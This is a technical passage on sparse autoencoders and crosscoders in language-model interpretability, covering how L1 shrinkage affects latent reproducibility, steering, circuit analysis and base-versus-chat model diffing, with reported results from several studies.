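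The study trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with k = 64 and five random seeds. It ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when it set their activations to zero. It counted a latent as matched if another run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents had a match. Adding an L1 term with a coefficient of 0.3 raised this to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction stayed near 0.139.

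Most of the benefit went to these important latents. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents with a match rose from 45.8% to 57.3%. The L1 penalty had this effect without being the main source of sparsity, since the limit of 64 still determined nearly all the active latents.

The study also compared several designs by the share of their 50 most important latents that had a match in another run:

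| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

(The JumpReLU autoencoders in this study set their thresholds from the data on a schedule instead of learning them with a penalty.)

The results for gated autoencoders on GPT-2 point to the penalty on magnitudes as a cause, and suggest that penalising gates is not a substitute. These autoencoders have an L1 penalty on their gate values, but it does not act on the gains and offsets that set the magnitudes. Adding a penalty of 0.3 on the activations themselves raised the share with a match from 11% to 98%. With a penalty of 0.1, the share was 89% when the penalty could change only the gains and magnitude offsets, and 10% when it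 could change only the shared encoder weights.

Latents can match across runs and still be wrong, because the L1 penalty biases them toward common vectors in the data in the same way every time. On GPT-2, the number of latents moderately aligned with the dominant direction rose from about 65 to 1,307 of the 3,072 in each autoencoder when the coefficient was 0.3. With the dominant direction removed from the matched pairs, their average cosine still rose from 0.17 to 0.83, so this bias was not the only reason for the matches.

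The added penalty may also have brought back some shrinkage. The stable reconstruction error does not rule this out, because if the reconstructions outside the dominant direction became 5% too short and nothing else changed, the unexplained share would rise by only about 0.002.

The study also tested a remedy that avoids this risk. It removed the dominant direction from the data, trained without an L1 penalty, and added the direction back to the finished reconstruction. On GPT-2, 73% of the most important latents then had a match. In the other models with the problem, the share rose to between 81 and 99.5%, and the reconstruction of everything outside the dominant direction improved. The two Gemma models hardly had the problem. An L1 term is therefore one way to make important latents reproducible in certain models, but a good dictionary doesn't generally require one.

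### How much of the improvement comes from removing shrinkage

The measurements of γ show that moving the penalty from activations to gates removes the overall bias, but not that this bias caused the lower fidelity of L1 autoencoders. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders also activate different latents, learn different dictionaries and suppress weak activations that would otherwise raise L0. In some comparisons they also have fewer dead latents.

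The size of the bias limits how much a simple correction could achieve. Dividing all reconstructions by γ lowers the average squared error by

R(1/γ − 1)²,

where R is the average squared length of the reconstructions. For the L1 autoencoder on Gemma-7B with an L0 of 27.8 and γ = 0.88, this is about 2% of R. Correcting each latent separately could help more, but the rescale-and-shift control did this on GELU-1L and left most of the gap to gated autoencoders. Frozen-support refinement likewise closed only part of the gap to TopK.

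Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders should all have γ = 1 at convergence, yet at the same L0 they differ in fidelity, in their number of dense latents and in how reproducible their latents are. Shrinkage cannot account for these differences, so how they choose latents and how they are trained must also matter. These factors presumably explain part of their advantage over L1 autoencoders too, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing that advantage to the lack of shrinkage.

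A cleaner experiment would keep the selection method fixed and vary only the penalty on magnitude. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes close with TopK autoencoders on Pythia-1.4B. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0 to 0.3 changed the error outside the dominant direction by less than 1%. At a coefficient of 3, the error was 20% higher, but the penalty had also cut L0 from 64 to about 50, so weaker activations and fewer active latents both contributed.

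These results suggest that an L1 penalty does little harm to reconstruction when something else limits the number of active latents. An L1 autoencoder has no other limit, so its penalty must be heavy enough to produce all of the sparsity. Separating selection from magnitude may therefore help mainly by removing the need for a heavy penalty on magnitude, which would improve the choice of latents and the dictionary as well as the activations.

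Removing shrinkage is valuable to anyone who uses activations as measurements, even if it explains little of the improvement in fidelity. But none of these designs corrects for regression dilution, features that cancel in the input, or one latent absorbing another's direction, so activations can be misleading even when the reconstruction is unbiased.

### Current use

Chaudhry and colleagues describe JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency. Google's public Gemma Scope collection uses JumpReLU, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses TopK for most of its language-model experiments and BatchTopK for its image experiments. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines a JumpReLU encoder with a tanh penalty. Researchers still use gated autoencoders for comparison and as a starting point for new designs such as the signed version.

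The choice of autoencoder depends partly on what a project needs to control. TopK is convenient when every input must have the same L0, and BatchTopK when only the average matters. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and processes inputs independently during training, but reaching a particular L0 requires several runs or a penalty that targets that L0.

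## How shrinkage distorts the interpretation of a model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out which features a model represents, how strong they are and what they do. Shrinkage affects some of these uses more than others. It hardly matters for identifying what a strongly active latent responds to, but it can lead researchers comparing two models to mistake a concept that both share for a new one.

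### Ratios, order and missing features

When a latent's decoder direction does not overlap with that of any other active latent, shrinkage lowers its activation by λ/2, however strong its feature is. This preserves differences between the latent's activations but not their ratios, so reporting that an activation rose by 2 is safer than reporting that it doubled, provided that the latent was active on both inputs.

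The L1 penalty sets a latent to zero when its feature is weaker than λ/2, so an inactive latent may mean that the feature is weak rather than absent. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature has strength 3 on ten inputs and 0.4 on ninety others. The latent activates only on the first ten, so the feature looks rare and always strong. Anyone who describes the latent using only the inputs that activate it will miss most of the feature's occurrences.

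When latents have overlapping directions, the amount lost also depends on which other latents are active, so the order of the activations can be wrong. For example, if λ = 0.6, two latents with a cosine of −0.5 might both be active, each for a feature of strength 1.2. Each loses 0.6, leaving an activation of 0.6. An isolated feature of strength 1.0 loses only 0.3, leaving an activation of 0.7, so it ranks above both of the stronger features.

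The same thing can happen to one latent on different inputs. With λ = 0.6, a feature with a constant strength of 1.2 has an activation of 0.9 alone, 0.6 alongside a feature at a cosine of −0.5, and 1.0 alongside one at a cosine of 0.5. Researchers often interpret a latent from the texts that activate it most, and those texts will over-represent inputs without an opposed feature. These figures are for optimal activations, which a trained encoder only approximates, and it is unclear how often such reversals occur in practice.

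### Thresholds

Bal lists ranking features, comparing inputs and setting thresholds for anomaly signals among the uses that L1 shrinkage affects. A monitor that raises an alarm when an isolated latent's activation exceeds T does so only when the feature exceeds T + λ/2. The shift does no harm if someone chose T by testing the same autoencoder on labelled examples, because that choice already allows for it, but it matters if they keep T after retraining the autoencoder with a different λ.

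Shrinkage also shifts thresholds defined as a fraction of a latent's maximum activation. With λ = 1, a feature that reaches a strength of 2 has a maximum activation of 1.5. A threshold at half of that, 0.75, corresponds to a strength of 1.25, or 63% of the feature's true maximum. For a feature that reaches 20, the same rule corresponds to 51%, so the rule is stricter for weak features than for strong ones.

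### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a decoder direction to its internal activity, or fixes a latent at a chosen activation, and observes how the output changes. Shrinkage makes the intervention too weak if the researcher bases its strength on recorded activations, but has no effect if they find the right strength by trying several.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) sets the strength in this second way. It uses an L1 autoencoder with 16,384 latents and fixes the latents most related to hazards at one or two times their average activation on correctly detected cases. If a feature's average strength is g, the lower setting gives about g − λ/2 and the higher one about 2g − λ. The higher setting is at least g whenever g is at least λ, so doubling is a crude protection against shrinkage. With the study's L1 coefficient of 0.005, λ/2 is 0.0025 if the training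 loss sums the squared error over the 3,584 dimensions, and about 9 if it averages it.

Having to raise the steering strength is not by itself a sign of shrinkage. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) steered a chat model with two latents learned without an L1 penalty. Both made the model refuse a harmless question about making cheese. One needed only its highest recorded activation, but the other worked best at five times that level.

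There is little direct evidence of how much shrinkage harms steering. Bal tested steering and ablation on TopK autoencoders for the toy network and on a published L1 autoencoder for GPT-2 small, but the underlying models differ, so the results can't isolate the effect of the penalty. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* gives more direct evidence. It briefly fine-tunes autoencoders so that the language model's predictions change less when reconstructions replace the original activity. Fine-tuning substantially improved ReLU autoencoders' scores on a test of whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, but it worsened their scores on a test of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The paper suggests shrinkage and poorer reconstructions as possible reasons why ReLU autoencoders had more room to improve than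 TopK ones, but doesn't separate their effects.

### Circuits and spliced reconstructions

Circuit analysis traces which latents contribute to a particular output. Researchers usually write the model's activity as x = x̂ + e, where the error term e holds whatever the reconstruction misses. Keeping e leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the part of a feature lost to shrinkage is then carried by e instead of the latent. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 is split into 1.5 in the latent and 0.5 in e. Setting the latent to zero removes only three quarters of the feature, so the feature's measured effect is too small.

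Shrinkage can change which latent seems most important. Suppose one feature has strength 2 and raises some output by 1 per unit, and another has strength 1 and raises it by 2.5 per unit. Their true effects are 2 and 2.5. With λ = 1 and no overlap between the features, each strength shrinks by 0.5, so the measured effects are 1.5 and 1.25, and the less important feature ranks first.

The bias partly cancels when researchers compare two versions of an input, such as an original sentence and an altered one. The λ/2 drops out of the difference if an isolated latent is active on both, but the measured change is too small if the latent is active on only one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes such comparisons with 425,984 latents across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about 10,700 to 31,100 of them receive a non-zero score on each example. Shrinkage should not distort those scores much,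 because the study uses JumpReLU autoencoders.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reports that the error term is often among the largest contributors in circuits, so it is unclear what important information the term contains. Shrinkage adds part of every active feature to this term, but other reconstruction failures also contribute to it. The paper predicts that more accurate autoencoders will help, but does not test this on circuits. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) refitted the decoder and a scale for each latent without the L1 penalty as a precaution. Measuring how this refitting affects circuit analysis would require tracing the same circuits before and after it.

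Some experiments leave out e and run the model on x̂ alone, so later layers receive weakened features in the wrong proportions. The effect on perplexity can be considerable. Refitting the decoders of six L1 autoencoders for Pythia-70m removed about a quarter of the rise caused by running the model on x̂ alone.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a finding that reconstruction errors raised a model's loss more than random errors of equal size. This is weak evidence that shrinkage errors are especially harmful, because later studies found that the difference disappeared with another kind of random error. Shrinkage errors could still be especially harmful, since they lie along directions that the model uses, which a random error of the same size mostly misses.

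### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

The best-documented case of misinterpretation concerns chat-tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which simply continues text, into one that answers users. To find out what this training adds, researchers can use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reads the activity of both models on the same text and describes it with one shared dictionary. Each latent j has a single activation fⱼ but two decoder directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. The L1 version minimises the squared errors for the two models plus

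λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖).

If a latent is useful for only one model, its decoder direction for the other should have a length near zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths with a score called the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)].

Δ is 0.5 when the base and chat directions have equal lengths and 1 when the base direction is zero. Minder and colleagues call latents with a Δ of at least 0.9 chat-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those up to 0.1 base-only. A latent that looks chat-only could represent a concept the model learned during chat-tuning. But Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce such a latent for a concept both models have.

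### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty reduces a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model represents the concept. The penalty applies separately to the latent's contribution to each model, and so does soft thresholding. For example, if λ = 1 and a concept contributes 0.4 to the base model's activity and 2.0 to the chat model's whenever it is present, the crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as 0 and 1.5. The concept then looks entirely new in the chat model.

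A concept that contributes five times as much to the chat model would have had a Δ of 0.9 anyway, just enough to count as chat-only. But the penalty can do the same to concepts that the models share more evenly:

| True contribution (base, chat) | Δ without shrinkage | Reconstructed with λ = 1 | Δ with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 2.0 | 0.90 | 0, 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5 | 1.00 |
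| 0.6, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 2.0, 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.50 |

Shrinkage alone would not cause this error. If an ordinary L1 autoencoder were trained on the two models' vectors joined end to end, the penalty would depend on the joint length √(‖b‖² + ‖c‖²), and contributions of 0.4 and 2.0 would become about 0.30 and 1.51. Both are too low, but their ratio is right and Δ stays at 0.9. Minder and colleagues point out that adding the two lengths instead tends to push one of them to zero. This is helpful if a concept belongs to only one model, but misleading if it is only weaker in the other.

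### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose the concept's contribution has length 1 in each model. A single shared latent then incurs a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same activation incur λ each and give the same reconstruction, so the L1 loss is the same for both solutions. If the penalty used the joint length of the two models' decoder vectors instead, it would be 1.41λ for the shared latent and still 2λ for the separate ones.

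The L1 version can even favour the separate latents when the dictionary has too few latents. Suppose a concept is sometimes present in both models, sometimes only in the chat model and sometimes only in the other model. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. Two latents, one per model, reconstruct the inputs equally well at the same penalty and leave one latent free for something else. The chat latent then looks specific to the chat model, although the concept is specific to that model on only some of the inputs where the latent is active.

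Decoupling can occur without any activation being too low, so it is not shrinkage in the usual sense. Lowering λ would reduce complete shrinkage but would not break the tie in the L1 loss. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch, should help with both problems. It does not penalise the length of a decoder direction, and a concept present in both models counts once towards the limit if it has a shared latent but twice if it has separate ones.

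Anthropic researchers had already seen a pattern that fits decoupling. In 2025 they reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that when they compared two models, the interpretable latents exclusive to one resembled those exclusive to the other and activated in similar contexts. For a base model and its assistant version, both sets responded to examples of chatbot behaviour. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models may sometimes use the same direction on different occasions.

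### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were misleading, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which Wright and Sharkey's scale factors for autoencoders inspired. It takes a latent's activations f and its chat direction c, and asks how much of this signal some other set of vectors y contains. The answer is the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ)c − yᵢ‖²,

summed over inputs. The solution is

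β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ)(c · yᵢ) / (‖c‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²).

In a simple case where the latent is either on or off, β is proportional to how often the concept is present in y when the latent is on.

The test uses β to form two ratios. The error ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's, where y is what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct in each model when latent j is left out. A high value is a sign of complete shrinkage, because the concept is present in the base model but missing from its reconstruction. If the true contributions are 0.5 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, and the latent's base direction is zero, the error ratio is 0.5, the true proportion.

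The reconstruction ratio uses each model's full reconstruction as y. A high value is a sign of latent decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept in the base model's reconstruction. The ratio is 1 if a base-only latent with the same direction and activation represents the concept, and 0 if there is only complete shrinkage.

Some correlation with other features is normal, so Minder and colleagues did not require the ratios to be exactly zero. They counted a latent as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

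### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. Judged by decoder length, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Most of the 3,176 failed the latent-scaling test, and 2,132 (67%) were false even by a more lenient standard that rejected only latents with a ratio above 0.6. One of the 134 BatchTopK latents was false by the lenient standard.

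The error ratios of the L1 latents reached only about 0.5, so the 2,132 rejections must come mainly from high reconstruction ratios. The rejections are better evidence of decoupling than of complete shrinkage, though many latents showed signs of both. The error ratio also rose with how often a latent was active (rank correlation 0.83). Wright and Sharkey similarly found that frequent latents needed larger corrections. The simple λ/2 rule predicts neither result.

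Minder and colleagues next tested whether the supposedly new latents caused the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activity, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. To measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They ranked the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, and compared the top and bottom halves.

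For BatchTopK, adding the half of the latents with the higher Δ reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens measured in each response by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. Ranking by decoder length had therefore identified the latents that mattered. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did about as well as the other half or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half for BatchTopK.

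Both crosscoders captured the same total difference between the models. With either one, replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 78% over those nine tokens and by 59% over full responses. The L1 crosscoder captured the effects of chat-tuning, but using its decoder lengths to locate those effects attributed them to the wrong latents.

This also affected what people could learn by reading the latents. The L1 chat-only latents with the highest ratios scored lowest on an automatic test of interpretability, whereas BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios. The BatchTopK chat-only latents included some for harmful requests, questions about the model's own feelings, and false statements by the user.

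### Other models and limits

The pattern recurred in two Llama models and in two cases of more specialised training, one on medical text and one that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning:

| Further training | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
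| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

A method that finds no new latents cannot find false ones, so the zeros in the last two rows are not evidence of accuracy. BatchTopK may miss real changes. Minder and colleagues note that it ranks a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model above a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. To remove this bias, they tried a version that selected latents separately for each model. It found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and no more of the latents were truly specific to the chat model.

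The two crosscoders also differ in how they select latents, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty on decoder lengths. All the experiments used middle layers of fairly small models. Over full responses, the chat model activity that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the reconstruction did. A latent that passes the test may still be an old concept that the chat model uses in new situations, which a crosscoder cannot distinguish from a new concept.

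### Later crosscoders

Several later studies use BatchTopK. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, chose it because L1 penalties can cause shrinkage and latent decoupling. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) follows Minder and colleagues and uses it to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it to compare models with different architectures, and warns that the joint loss favours shared latents.

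Some recent work still uses L1 penalties. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) combines a TopK limit of 400 with a small L1 term. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used L1 crosscoders to compare versions of a model from different stages of its initial training. They estimated how much setting a latent to zero would change each version's preference for the correct word, then compared the sizes of these effects between versions instead of relying on decoder lengths.

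Comparing the effect of removing a latent across versions of a model is a good way to find latents that matter for a task, but it does not correct complete shrinkage. If the penalty has reduced a latent's decoder direction to zero for one version, removing the latent has no effect there, and the concept appears to belong only to the other versions. In Pythia-1B, for example, a latent for compound nouns had all of its measured effect after 4 billion training tokens and none after 1 billion or 286 billion. The model may have used the concept only temporarily, but complete shrinkage or decoupling could produce the same result. Latent scaling would be one way to check.

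Kassem and colleagues found that BatchTopK crosscoders still fail when further training changes a model only slightly, such as by giving it a few false beliefs. These changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so shared latents fill nearly all of the dictionary. The researchers' method reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activity. It found latents that could strengthen or weaken the new behaviour in ten models deliberately trained to have quirks.
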